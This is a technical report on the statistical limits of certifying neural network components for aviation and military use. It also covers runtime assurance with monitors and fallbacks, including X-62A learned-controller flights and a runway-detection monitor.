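The aviation target for catastrophic failures is a rate per flight hour, so testing has to be measured in hours of operation. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below one failure in a billion hours takes about three billion failure-free hours, or roughly 342,000 years.

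Butler and Finelli made this argument for conventional software in their 1993 NASA paper, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. Their slightly stricter example allows a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour mission. At that rate, testers would wait an average of 1.14 million years for the first failure, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running side by side.

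Butler and Finelli also examined several ways around the problem, and the most promising applies to slow systems. If a system receives one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected test time falls to 16 days. But a flight control system handles ten or more inputs a second, and its designers can do little to slow it down.

Another idea is to correct faults as they appear and extrapolate the improvement in reliability. For one experimental program, the trend implied that developers would have to remove 23 faults and that finding the last would take about 340,000 years.

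Redundancy reduces failures less than it would if programs failed independently, because programmers tend to make mistakes on the same difficult inputs. If three separately written programs vote, and each fails independently on one input in a million, the majority will be wrong on only about three in a trillion. But in an experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 versions of a program processed a million inputs and failed together far more often than independence would predict. Neural networks trained on the same images seem at least as likely to share mistakes.

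Rare joint failures are also hard to measure. If two versions fail together on average once in ten million hours, a century of continuous testing has only about an 8% chance of revealing a joint failure.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion using Bayesian statistics, which treat probability as a degree of belief that evidence can change. For an observer with essentially no prior opinion, the chance that a system will run for another *t* hours after *t*₀ hours without failure is

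t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 failure-free hours, this gives even odds of another 1,000, but only a 0.1% chance of another million.

These calculations mostly assume that tests run at the speed of real operation. A frozen network without memory can run much faster. The collision avoidance system that Christensen and colleagues measured took 46 microseconds per query, and such a system needs to produce only about one advisory a second in flight. Three billion flight hours would require about 1.1 × 10¹³ advisories, which 1,000 processors could calculate in about six days.

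Computing time is therefore no longer the main obstacle for a small network, but testers would still need 1.1 × 10¹³ realistic encounters and the correct answer for each. If their simulator omitted a situation that arises once in 100 million hours, and the network always failed in it, the true failure rate would be at least ten times the target. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), a look back at their earlier work, Littlewood and Strigini recognised that faster computers had made very long simulated tests feasible, but that confidence now depended more on the test equipment and the oracle.

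### What prior evidence can add

Assessors usually know something about a system before they test it. They may know how carefully the team worked, how similar products performed, or what engineers have proved about the design. Bayesian statistics can combine this knowledge with test results and reduce the number of tests needed.

Suppose an assessor is 90% sure that a component never fails, and otherwise expects it to fail once in 10,000 demands. About 7,500 failure-free tests, a quarter of the usual number, would make the assessor 95% sure. An assessor who was already 95% sure would need no tests. Because the number of tests depends so heavily on the prior belief, that belief also needs supporting evidence.

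In Littlewood and Strigini's 1993 example, an observer sees a system run for 1,000 hours without failure and wants to conclude that it has a 50% chance of running for a million. With one plausible form of prior belief, the observer must have put that chance at 46% before the test began, so the 1,000 hours raise it by only four percentage points.

A developer's record is of limited help. If a development method has succeeded in all *n* previous projects, and the assessor had no earlier opinion of it, the probability that it will succeed in the next one is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After ten successes out of ten, the next project still has about an 8% chance of failure. The formula also assumes that the new project resembles the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini knew of no convincing measure of similarity for software.

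It can be reasonable to believe that a small network never fails if testers have tried it on every input, but that belief is not credible for a pedestrian detector with a measured error rate of several percent. Evidence from an earlier version of the detector is also hard to reuse, because retraining can change any of its behaviour.

Even a small doubt about a strong claim can dominate the risk. Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, imagines that 90% of newly certified airliner models have an accident on at most one flight in ten million, while the other 10% have one on every hundredth flight. A passenger who knows only that a model is new and certified faces an accident risk of about one in 1,000 per flight. A weaker backup claim can greatly reduce this risk. If separate evidence showed that even the bad models have accidents on no more than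 one flight in 10,000, the risk would fall to about one in 100,000. Safe operation would then lower it further.

Authorities and researchers differ on how far to rely on such numbers. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the general safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing for software in its most demanding class, but its guidance accepts that such testing can hardly ever demonstrate ultra-high reliability. British nuclear guidance from the early 1990s barred anyone from assuming that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands. Littlewood and Strigini later stressed that they had never proposed a fixed limit, because the limit depends on the system and the available evidence.

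Ashmore, who worked at the UK Ministry of Defence's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (2014) that a measured failure rate helps to show that risks are as low as reasonably practicable. He also argues that developers can sometimes obtain one, though probably not in every case. This seems right for learned components too, since it is realistic to require thirty thousand independent tests for many of them, but not three billion hours of testing.

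### RoMA and gRoMA, step by step

Many networks make too many mistakes to pass a long series of tests without failure. In *Bounding the Black Box* (April 2026), Levy and Perl of the Hebrew University of Jerusalem proposed another way to certify such networks. Under their scheme, an authority first sets an acceptable failure probability and a range of disturbances, such as glare or sensor noise. The developer then measures the network with two existing tools that do not need its weights.

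The first tool, RoMA (Robustness Measurement and Assessment), examines one input at a time:

1. It makes many slightly altered copies of the input, for example 1,000 noisy versions of a photograph of a pedestrian.
2. It runs the network on each copy and records the confidence score of the highest-scoring wrong answer.
3. It checks whether these scores follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. If they do not, it rescales them with a standard formula, the Box-Cox transformation, and checks again.
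4. It uses the fitted curve to calculate the probability that a wrong answer's score will cross a chosen threshold.

The second tool, gRoMA, extends this to a whole category. It draws random inputs from the category, such as images of pedestrians, and runs RoMA on those the network classifies correctly. It then averages the results and uses Hoeffding's inequality to calculate how far the average could be from the true value.

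The bell curve lets RoMA estimate very small probabilities from few runs. Suppose that over 1,000 runs the wrong answers' scores average 0.20 with a standard deviation of 0.06, and the threshold is 0.50. The threshold is five standard deviations above the average, so the curve gives a failure probability of about one in 3.5 million.

But none of those runs came near the threshold, so the estimate depends entirely on the curve keeping its shape where there are no data. If one altered copy in 10,000 lands in a small region where the network fails, 1,000 runs have a 90% chance of missing it, and the scores can still look normal. In that case, the true failure rate would be about 350 times the estimate. Levy and Perl acknowledge that random sampling can miss a narrow but catastrophic weakness and lead to an unsafe system being certified.

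A more basic problem is that gRoMA leaves out every input the network misclassifies before any disturbance. A detector could miss 5% of pedestrians in clear photographs and still get an excellent score. The certificate would usefully describe how stable the detector's correct answers are, but the buyer would still need an ordinary error rate.

### How accurate the estimates are

In *Towards Robust LLMs*, Levy, Ashrov and Katz (2025) compared RoMA with Exact Count, which uses the network's weights. Exact Count keeps dividing the input space until each region is either entirely safe or entirely unsafe, then adds up the unsafe regions. On six small synthetic networks, RoMA's estimates were within one percentage point of the exact values.

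These networks had failure rates of between 10.6% and 95%. For the network with the lowest rate, RoMA estimated 9.6% instead of 10.6%. The researchers also ran RoMA on five ACAS Xu networks and estimated failure rates of 0.8% to 2.8%, but Exact Count did not finish within 24 hours on any of them, so there were no exact values for comparison. Levy and Perl nevertheless imply that the close agreement included ACAS Xu. No result so far tests RoMA at the very low failure rates that matter for catastrophic hazards.

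A normal distribution does not always fit either. When Levy and colleagues replaced words in film reviews with similar words, the scores were normally distributed for 82% of the sentences with one version of a small language model and 75% with another. When they introduced typing errors, the scores failed the normality test even after rescaling.

If this happens, Levy and Perl suggest changing the range of disturbances until the scores are normally distributed, for instance by testing similar words instead of typing errors. The resulting certificate would cover similar words but not typing errors, which people would still make. They also suggest testing every possible disturbance, which works only when there are few enough of them.

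Simple counting may be a better fallback. Levy and colleagues found that 94.4% of answers were still correct in a sample of sentences with typing errors, compared with 94.6% when they tested every possible error. Counting does not assume a bell curve, but it cannot support a claim that the failure rate is far below one divided by the number of tests.

### Why an error of one percentage point is too coarse

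If an estimated failure rate can be off by one percentage point, a network with an estimated rate of zero could still fail on one input in 100, which is ten million times higher than a one-in-a-billion target.

Hoeffding's inequality gives the number of independent tests needed to estimate a rate to within ε, with a probability of at most δ of being wrong:

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

The table uses 95% confidence and the speed of 46 microseconds per query on one processor.

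| Permitted error in the estimate | Tests | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 18,445 | Under a second |
| One in a million | About 1.8 × 10¹² | 2.7 years |
| One in a billion | About 1.8 × 10¹⁸ | 2.7 million years |

With Hoeffding's inequality, making the estimate ten times finer takes 100 times as many tests. Failure-free testing needs far fewer, and three million tests without a failure are enough to rule out a failure rate of one in a million. Hoeffding's inequality requires more because it has to hold for any failure rate, including 50%, where results vary much more by chance. A buyer who needs a very low rate should therefore look for a long series of tests without failures, if the component is good enough to produce one.

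Levy and Perl illustrate their scheme with an automatic braking system and a target of one failure in a billion operating hours, but give no measurements for this example. They say developers can calculate the sample size in advance, but they do not state it themselves. For a margin of error of one in a billion at 99% confidence, it is about 2.6 × 10¹⁸ images. Processing a billion images a second, this would take 84 years, even without the many altered copies of each image that RoMA needs.

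It also compares a target per hour with a probability per image. A camera that takes ten images a second produces 36,000 an hour. If a single wrong image could cause a failure, the network would need an error rate below 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁴ per image.

### From a system target to a component target

Most systems act on more than one image, which can make the component's target much easier to meet. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, works through an example from NASA's Ames Research Center. A system on a taxiing aircraft uses a camera to detect "No Entry" signs and warns the pilots if they are approaching a restricted area. The pilots also look for the signs, so a faulty warning counts as a minor failure, with a permitted rate of one per 1,000 flight hours.

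The safety team divides this allowance among the system's parts using a fault tree, a diagram of how failures of the parts combine into a failure of the whole system. The sign detection function gets 2 × 10⁻⁴, or one missed sign in 5,000 taxi operations.

The camera supplies 12 images while there is still time to stop, and the system reports a sign if the network finds it in at least six. The system therefore misses a sign only when the network misses it in seven or more images. If the network misses each image independently with probability *p*, the chance of this is

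P(missed sign) = Σ C(12, i) · pⁱ · (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ, for i = 7 to 12

where C(12, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* images out of 12. The result reaches the limit of 2 × 10⁻⁴ when *p* is about 0.124. Pai sets the requirement at 0.1, which gives about one missed sign in 20,000. A network that is wrong on one image in ten can therefore be good enough for this function. Pai calculates that 26,393 independent images are enough to estimate its error rate to within 1.2 percentage points with 99.9% confidence.

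This covers only missed signs, and Pai leaves false alarms to later work. It also relies on the images being independent, which consecutive video frames are not. Dirt that hides a sign in one frame will probably hide it in the next.

Suppose 1% of signs are so faded that the network misses them in all 12 images, and it misses the other signs in 9.1% of images. The network's average error rate is still 10%, but the system misses one sign in 100, which is 50 times the limit. Testing the network on more single images would only confirm the 10% error rate.

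Pai acknowledges the problem and uses independence only to set the requirement. Verification has to use realistic sequences and cannot rely on the formula. If testers treated each complete approach to a sign as one test, they would need 14,978 approaches without a missed sign to support the limit of one in 5,000 with 95% confidence.

Correlated images also provide less information than the same number of independent images. If the 26,393 images came from video in groups of 12, they would represent only about 2,200 approaches. In the worst case, where all 12 images in a group always gave the same result, the error in the estimate could be 4.2 percentage points instead of 1.2. Repeated approaches to the same sign at the same airport would add even less information.

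### Weighting failures by the operational profile

Researchers at the University of Liverpool, Dstl and other institutions have developed a model that takes the operational profile into account explicitly. In *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021), Dong, Huang and colleagues estimate the probability that a classifier will get its next random input wrong. They divide the input space into small cells, estimate how likely the next input is to fall in each cell, and estimate the classifier's failure rate within each one. The overall failure probability is then

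λ = Σ (probability of cell i) × (failure rate in cell i)

The cells must be small enough that every input in a cell has the same correct answer. One label can then serve as the oracle for all the random inputs tested there. This relies on the observation that images of different classes in real data sets are well separated, typically by three to seven times the size of the disturbances in robustness studies.

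Dong and colleagues compare the outputs with the correct label rather than with the classifier's original answer, so their model counts the ordinary mistakes that gRoMA leaves out. For example, a classifier that labels every input "dog" is perfectly stable, because its answer never changes, but it is almost useless.

An invented example with three very large cells shows the arithmetic.

| Conditions | Share of peacetime use | Failure rate | Contribution | Share of wartime use | Contribution |
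|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear day | 90% | 0.1% | 0.09% | 50% | 0.05% |
| Rain | 9% | 1% | 0.09% | 30% | 0.3% |
| Fog at night | 1% | 20% | 0.2% | 20% | 4% |
| Total | 100% | | 0.38% | 100% | 4.35% |

Fog at night makes up 1% of peacetime use but causes more than half the failures, so better training for those conditions would help most. Testers can also use the breakdown to see where extra tests would improve the estimate.

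Dong and colleagues introduce the model with a Siemens Mobility challenge in which each input is two numbers, and also present case studies with simulated underwater vehicles and a physical ground vehicle. Camera images are much harder because even a large data set covers only a tiny share of the possible cells. Estimates of how often inputs fall in the other cells, and of how the classifier behaves there, depend heavily on assumptions.

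The model also needs a target. Dong and colleagues obtain one by identifying hazards and working down a fault tree, much as Pai does. The principles they list for the whole system include "globally at least equivalent", which comes from French railway law and also appears in the UK Military Aviation Authority's notice on AI.

### When conditions change

In the table, the failure rate rises more than elevenfold between peace and war, although the classifier has not changed. A failure rate therefore depends on both the component and its operational profile. Littlewood and Strigini made the same point about conventional software in 1993, noting that an operating system's reliability differs greatly between sites.

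If no input becomes more than five times as common as it was in the tests, the failure rate cannot rise more than fivefold. A buyer who expects such changes can ask for a failure rate one-fifth as high, which takes five times as many tests. If engineers know the failure rate in each cell, they can also recalculate the total for a new profile without testing again, provided that the inputs within each cell stay much the same.

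Neither method works for conditions missing from the tests, which may include a new type of vehicle, a different camera or the first snowfall. Pai therefore argues that engineers should state how long they expect the input distribution to remain stable and describe the operational design domain carefully enough to include abnormal inputs.

### When an enemy chooses the inputs

A failure rate estimated by statistical testing applies only to inputs drawn from the tested profile, and an enemy can deliberately choose inputs that make the component fail. Suppose a buyer has confirmed through a long series of tests that a component fails on one input in a million. An enemy who captures a copy and can run it at 46 microseconds per query needs about 46 seconds, on average, to find a failure by random search. Once the enemy can reproduce that input in the field, the component may fail every time,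 and the one-in-a-million figure no longer predicts how often it will fail.

Levy and Perl explicitly exclude attacks from their certificate, because RoMA treats disturbances as random and natural. JSP 936 requires British military projects to consider foreseeable enemy action, so a RoMA certificate could be only part of a project's evidence.

A buyer can make statistical evidence more useful by reporting a separate failure rate for each condition and setting the target for the worst condition an enemy could create. If an enemy can use smoke to make most engagements resemble fog at night, the relevant failure rate in the example is 20%, not 0.38%. Showing a rate below one in 10,000 in each of 20 conditions would take about 600,000 failure-free tests in total.

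Estimating a failure rate for each condition still assumes that inputs within that condition arise by chance, but an enemy can choose the camouflage pattern, the angle of approach and the moment to attack. Testers can ask skilled attackers to search for failures and record how much time and access they had, but, as with search-based testing, finding none does not give a failure rate. The safest assumption is that the component will sometimes fail on inputs an enemy controls, so the rest of the system has to prevent the resulting harm.

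## Monitors and fallback systems around the component

Engineers can limit the harm from a learned component's failures without first proving that the component is safe. They surround it with conventional software that monitors the system and switches control to something simpler before an accident. This approach, called runtime assurance, suits a buyer who cannot inspect the component, because much of the safety evidence concerns the parts around it.

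### How runtime assurance works

The best-known pattern comes from the standards body ASTM. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), numbered F3269, is mainly for uncrewed aircraft. It uses the term "complex function" for any function that has not gone through accepted aerospace development assurance, including a learned one. Four conventionally built parts surround this function:

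1. An input manager discards or marks invalid data and checks that sensor readings are consistent.
2. A safety monitor compares the function's output, the aircraft's behaviour, or both with set limits.
3. A switch passes on commands from one source at a time, as the monitor directs.
4. One or more recovery functions, or fallbacks, keep the aircraft safe, for example by climbing.

The switching rule needs an outer limit that the aircraft must never cross and an inner limit at which the monitor switches to the fallback, early enough for the fallback to work. Suppose an aircraft is descending towards a minimum altitude at 50 metres a second. If detection and switching take one second, it loses 50 metres. If the fallback then pulls up with a net acceleration of 20 metres per second squared, the aircraft loses another 50²/(2 × 20) ≈ 63 metres. The monitor must therefore switch at least 113 metres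 above the minimum, plus a margin for sensor errors. At 100 metres a second, the distance grows to 350 metres, so the inner limit has to change with the speed of descent.

After a switch to the fallback, the aircraft may return to normal flight and the component may take over again. If the component keeps giving unsafe commands, the fallback stays in control. If the aircraft crosses the outer limit anyway, the runtime assurance has failed.

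Designers also have to identify the conditions in which the monitor can detect misbehaviour and at least one fallback can keep the aircraft safe. They may use the system only in those conditions. For example, a fallback that needs 200 metres of height to recover cannot protect the last part of a landing.

ASTM lists products whose source code is unavailable as a possible use for runtime assurance. It also expects developers to be able to upgrade the complex function after certification with fewer changes to the approval. But the monitor, switch and fallback must meet the level of assurance set by the safety assessment, normally level A if the component's failure could be catastrophic. ASTM also warns designers not to use runtime assurance to make up for a badly designed component.

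### Defence guidance

The Department of Defense's *Unmanned System Safety Engineering Precepts Guide for DoD Acquisition* (2021) recommends "deterministic checkpoints", at which an operator or conventional software reviews what the autonomous software plans to do and can stop it. It also suggests limiting how long functions that affect safety run, where they operate and how they can steer the vehicle. It cites the 2017 edition of ASTM's standard as an example.

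The US Air Force's *Using AI/Complex Functions to Support Safety Critical Functionality* (2022) warns that learned functions typically fall short of its verification expectations for safety-critical software, and that programmes may have to develop "specific architectures" for them. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) lists runtime assurance as a method for carrying out tests. This is sensible because testers need protection from a component before anyone knows how safe it is. The UK's Military Aviation Authority recommends using conventional monitors to make learned components less critical.

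Under MIL-STD-882E, adding a monitor may reduce the required assurance work less than designers hope. If the hazard is catastrophic, a function still has software criticality index 1 even when a monitor has time to override it, so the standard requires the same analysis of design and code.

### Three kinds of monitor

| What the monitor checks | Example of an alarm | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
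| Outputs, or the resulting behaviour, against a safe envelope | The aircraft is about to descend too low | A wrong output within the limits |
| Inputs against the operational design domain | Visibility is below the stated minimum | A mistake on an ordinary input |
| The model's own uncertainty | The network reports low confidence | A confident mistake |

An envelope monitor needs a definition of unacceptable outcomes, but not of the right output. It works the same way whether a dangerous command came from a neural network, a programming mistake or a disoriented pilot.

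Checking inputs against the domain is easy when the domain consists of ranges of numbers, as it does for the helicopter weight estimator. Checking an image for a condition such as clear weather is much harder, and ASTM's input manager does not solve this problem. It can reject a compass heading of 400 degrees, but it would accept a photograph of thick fog because the photograph is valid data.

A network's estimate of its own uncertainty can also serve as a monitor. The estimates are well calibrated if, for example, the things it calls 90% likely happen 90% of the time. But Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System*, warn that calibration holds only for the kind of data the network handles well. This monitor is therefore weakest on unfamiliar images, where the system needs it most, because the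 network may be badly wrong and still very confident.

### The arithmetic of containment

Suppose the component fails dangerously once in 10,000 hours and the system's target is one failure in a billion hours. If the failures are independent,

system failure rate = component failure rate × share of failures that get through

10⁻⁹ = 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻⁵

The monitor, switch and fallback together must therefore leave no more than ten in every million component failures uncontained. They reach that limit if, per million failures, the monitor misses four, the switch sticks in one and the fallback does not work in five.

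This makes the component's own target testable. Ten copies running in parallel could complete the roughly 30,000 failure-free hours the target requires in about four months.

Testing whether the monitor and fallback contain the component's failures is harder. To show with 95% confidence that no more than one failure in 100,000 goes uncontained, testers would have to observe about 300,000 component failures and see every one contained. If the component fails once every 10,000 hours, this would take three billion hours, which is as long as it would take to test the whole system directly.

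The saving therefore depends on getting evidence about the monitor and fallback in other ways. Both are conventional software, so developers can use the DO-178C process. They can also test them in simulation by feeding the system dangerous commands. These commands have to resemble the component's real failures, which nobody can list in advance. The resemblance matters less for an envelope monitor, because it reacts to altitude and speed whatever the reason for the command.

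The calculation also has to be repeated when the supplier updates the model. If the new version fails once in 1,000 hours, the system fails ten times as often, even with the same monitor.

### Shared causes of failure

Multiplying the component's failure probability by that of the monitor and fallback is valid only if the monitor and fallback are no more likely to fail when the component fails than at other times. A frozen altimeter breaks this assumption. If it reads too high, the component descends too far, and a monitor that uses the same altimeter detects nothing wrong.

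If a fraction β of the component's failures have a cause that also disables the monitor or fallback, and a fraction *q* of the rest get through, then

share that gets through = β + (1 − β) · q

If *q* is one in 100,000 and β is only one in 1,000, the share is about one in 1,000. The system then fails once in ten million hours, 100 times its target rate. Making the monitor ten times more reliable would barely help, because nearly all the remaining failures come from the shared cause.

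Even with separate sensors, the component and monitor can fail together if they share a power supply, processor or terrain map, or if their developers worked from the same mistaken requirement. In war, an enemy can deliberately make both fail, for instance by jamming the satellite navigation they use. Under the Department of Defense's guide, designers should minimise common-cause failures that lead to high or serious risks. For airliners, the FAA's rule against catastrophic single failures would prohibit a design in which one faulty altimeter could cause a crash, however small β was.

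### A flight controller inside an envelope

Runtime assurance suits flight control well because instruments can measure altitude, speed and acceleration without using the component's outputs. ASTM's example is the automatic ground collision avoidance system on US Air Force F-16s, in which the "complex function" is the human pilot. The system predicts the flight path and compares it with the terrain. If a crash is imminent, it rolls the wings level, pulls up, and returns control to the pilot once the aircraft is clear.

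A complete switch can be abrupt, and it interrupts whatever the aircraft was doing. A filter instead changes the command gradually. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, tested a filter on the X-62A, a modified F-16 that the US Air Force Test Pilot School uses for experiments. The filter repeatedly predicts what would happen if the aircraft began a level 180-degree turn immediately. The closer this escape turn would come to breaking a limit, the more weight the filter gives to it:

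command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × escape command

When λ is 0, the pilot has full control, and when it is 1, the filter does. At a λ of 0.8, the pilot's request for 4 g and the 1 g needed for the escape turn combine into a command for 1.6 g, which the aircraft receives.

In September 2024, the team flew 14 tests over five flights, in which a pilot tried to break limits on altitude, acceleration and position. In one test, the aircraft had to stay between 18,700 and 22,700 feet. Singletary and colleagues count all 14 tests as successes, although acceleration sometimes exceeded its limit by a fraction of a g. The filter clipped the commands correctly, but the aircraft's controls responded in a more complicated way than the filter's simplified model predicted. The aircraft also bobbed up and down when the pilot pushed against the altitude limits, and the filter began to intervene further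 above the altitude floor than necessary.

These flights are good evidence that a filter can restrain an uncooperative operator, though the operator was human. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) reports an earlier simulation in which a neural network controlled an X-62A. After the researchers tuned the filter, it kept the aircraft within its limits.

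### Learned controllers on the X-62A

Learned controllers have flown the real X-62A since late 2022 under an older and simpler safety system. The Air Current reports that the aircraft's "safety trips" monitor more than 200 limits. When the aircraft approaches one, a trip disengages the experimental controller, stabilises the aircraft and gives control to a human safety pilot. Engineers first proved this system in the late 1990s and left its core unchanged when they added machine learning. The chief test pilot at the US Air Force Test Pilot School said that every test was therefore no riskier than normal F-16 flying.

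In 2023, learned controllers flew the X-62A in practice dogfights against a crewed F-16. According to the US Air Force, the safety pilots never had to disengage the AI, but this does not show how often the automatic trips disengaged it.

In autumn 2025, at least five learned controllers flew the aircraft in about six live flights for a project called Have Remy, trying to dodge simulated missiles. Aerospace America reports that the crew took over once a controller had dodged the missile, been hit or exceeded safety parameters. To turn left, one controller banked right and pushed the nose away, lifting the crew out of their seats. A manoeuvre can therefore be very strange without necessarily being outside the envelope.

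In April 2026, a learned controller used live infrared data to intercept a T-38 jet. *Edwards AFB upgrades X-62 VISTA into open autonomy testbed with live sensors*, in Military & Aerospace Electronics, reports 27 intercepts in eight flights. Kohler's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* describes a parallel programme that tested new safety rules to stop autonomous controllers from exceeding limits set by their users. Neither account gives the number of interventions or false alarms.

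The X-62A flights show that a conventional safety envelope can make it reasonable to fly a learned controller whose own safety has not been established. There were far too few flights to estimate a failure rate, and they relied on a safety pilot on board, which an uncrewed aircraft lacks. Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues (2022), in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control*, analysed a proposed test with three layers of protection around a neural network: a filter, the aircraft's safety trips and a safety pilot. They also limited the test to daylight, good weather and airspace without other traffic, restrictions that combat would not allow.

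### A vision system that finds the runway

A camera-based system can make a dangerous mistake while its output stays within every limit a monitor checks. If it wrongly reports that no runway is in view, there is no position to check. If it labels a friendly helicopter as a drone, the label is still a valid one. A monitor needs other information to recognise these errors.

Valentin and colleagues, from Stanford University and an Airbus research centre, used the known shape of the runway. Their network finds the four corners of the runway in an image and estimates the uncertainty of each coordinate. The monitor then makes a geometric check:

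1. It calculates the aircraft position and orientation that best fit the four corners.
2. It works out where the corners would appear in the image from there.
3. It measures how far these points are from the network's corners, relative to the stated uncertainties.
4. If the total disagreement is too large, it rejects the result.

GPS receivers use a similar method to detect faulty satellite signals. The four corners give eight coordinates, and the aircraft's position and orientation have six unknowns, so only two numbers are left over for checking consistency.

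The researchers trained the network on 10,093 runway images and evaluated it on 1,261 others. Three versions with their new output layer located the corners with average errors of 0.5 to 0.8 pixels, compared with 1.5 to 10.6 pixels for conventional versions. All ran at 30 to 60 images a second on a laptop. The stated uncertainties were slightly too small, and Valentin and colleagues suggest increasing them by about 20% for safety-critical use.

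To test the monitor, they imitated a real mistake in which the network put the far end of the runway 184 metres too close. They introduced this error into every evaluation image, and the resulting disagreement scores were clearly separate from the normal ones. But they tested only this kind of artificial fault and reported no detection or false alarm rates.

The researchers had also cropped every image to include the whole runway, so the study did not test what happens when a system misses the runway altogether. The geometric check cannot start without four corners.

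Errors that move the corners together can also defeat the check. If the network shifts all four slightly to the left, they look much like the corners of the same runway seen from an aircraft pointing slightly to the right, and the calculation may find a good fit. The monitor becomes less effective as the errors become more correlated, and it cannot detect perfectly correlated errors. A parallel runway of the same size could cause a similar problem, because its corners would fit together perfectly.

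An independent source can catch some of these errors. If satellite navigation puts the aircraft two kilometres from the runway in clear weather, a network that finds no runway is probably wrong. For target recognition, a transponder reply can contradict the label "drone", but this monitor cannot distinguish a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder from an enemy. Limits on where and when a weapon may fire reduce the number of wrong targets within reach, but they do not identify the right target among those that remain.

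### When the fallback is unsafe or missing

A fallback that is safe in peacetime may be dangerous in combat. Levelling off can make an aircraft an easy target for a missile. An anti-aircraft gun can hold its fire, but this exposes the people it is defending. According to the Department of Defense's guide, what counts as safe depends on the situation. Armed weapons are unsafe while troops are transporting them, for example, but may be in a safe state during an attack.

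Designers can provide several fallbacks, and ASTM requires a rule for choosing between them. A fallback may still not cover everything the component can do. The escape turn Singletary and colleagues designed assumes the aircraft is upright, but the missile-dodging controllers sometimes rolled their aircraft 180 degrees. The two systems did not fly together, but the escape turn would have needed changes to protect an aircraft during such manoeuvres.

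Even small gaps in the fallback's coverage can dominate the risk. If the fallback is unusable for 5% of flying time, and the component fails as often then as at other times, at least 5% of the component's failures become system failures. If the component fails once in 10,000 hours, the system fails at least once in 200,000 hours, which is 5,000 times the target rate. While the fallback is unusable, the safety case depends entirely on the component. Safety Nets avoid this problem because each fallback is a stored correction for a known mistake, but that requires testing every input in advance.

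### False alarms

If the component fails once in 10,000 hours and the monitor raises a false alarm once in 100 hours, about 99 of every 100 alarms will be false. Each false alarm may end a mission, and crews will be tempted to switch the monitor off. ASTM advises designers to set an acceptable false alarm rate in the specification.

False alarms also affect safety, because each one makes the system rely on the fallback. If the fallback fails five times in a million uses, a false alarm every 100 hours causes one fallback failure in 20 million hours. This alone is 50 times the target rate, unless the component can take over again in time.

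False alarms are a bigger problem with cameras because they supply so many images. At 30 images a second, a landing monitor threshold with a 1% false alarm rate per image would produce more than 1,000 false alarms an hour. A rate of one in a million would reduce this to about one every nine hours, but the threshold on the monitor's disagreement score would have to be almost three times as high. Requiring several bad images in a row before raising an alarm would remove many brief false alarms but delay the response to a real failure.

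### Learned monitors

Where no conventional check exists, developers may train a second network to recognise fog, unfamiliar images or likely mistakes by the original component. If the safety case relies on this second network to miss no more than a few failures in a million, developers need the same kind of evidence for it that they could not obtain for the original component. If both networks learned from the same images, they may also fail on the same inputs.

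Even the landing monitor is partly learned. It uses conventional geometry, but the network supplies the uncertainties that determine how much disagreement the monitor tolerates. If the network overstates these uncertainties, the monitor becomes less sensitive.

If a learned monitor catches 29 out of 29 representative component failures, testers can be 95% confident that it catches at least 90% of such failures. For a component that fails dangerously once in 10,000 hours, catching 90% of failures and switching to a reliable fallback would reduce the rate to one in 100,000 hours. That meets the target for a major failure condition but is still 10,000 times the rate allowed for a catastrophic one.
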